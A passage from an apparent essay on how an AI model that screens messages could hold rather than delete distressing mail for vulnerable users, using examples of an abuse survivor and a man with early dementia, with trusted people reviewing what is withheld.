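For some recipients, the designs in the table's autonomy-respecting column would be cruel or dangerous. A woman whose former husband sends her abusive messages may not want to see even their subject lines in a daily evening digest. But if the assistant deleted them, she wouldn't know that he had threatened to come to the house on Friday, and the police would have no evidence. The assistant could instead hold the messages, and she could ask a friend to read them each day and call her about any threat. She would still know that the assistant was holding messages and be able to read them herself.

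A man with early dementia might agree that letters from the hospital should wait until his daughter visits. He gives up immediate access but knows about the arrangement, and her visit ends the delay. As his memory gets worse, knowing about it may mean less to him, and he may stop asking whether anything has arrived. A check by another person then matters more, since he can no longer notice what is missing. If his daughter wrote the rules, it would be better for someone else, such as his son or a nurse, to review the withheld letters.
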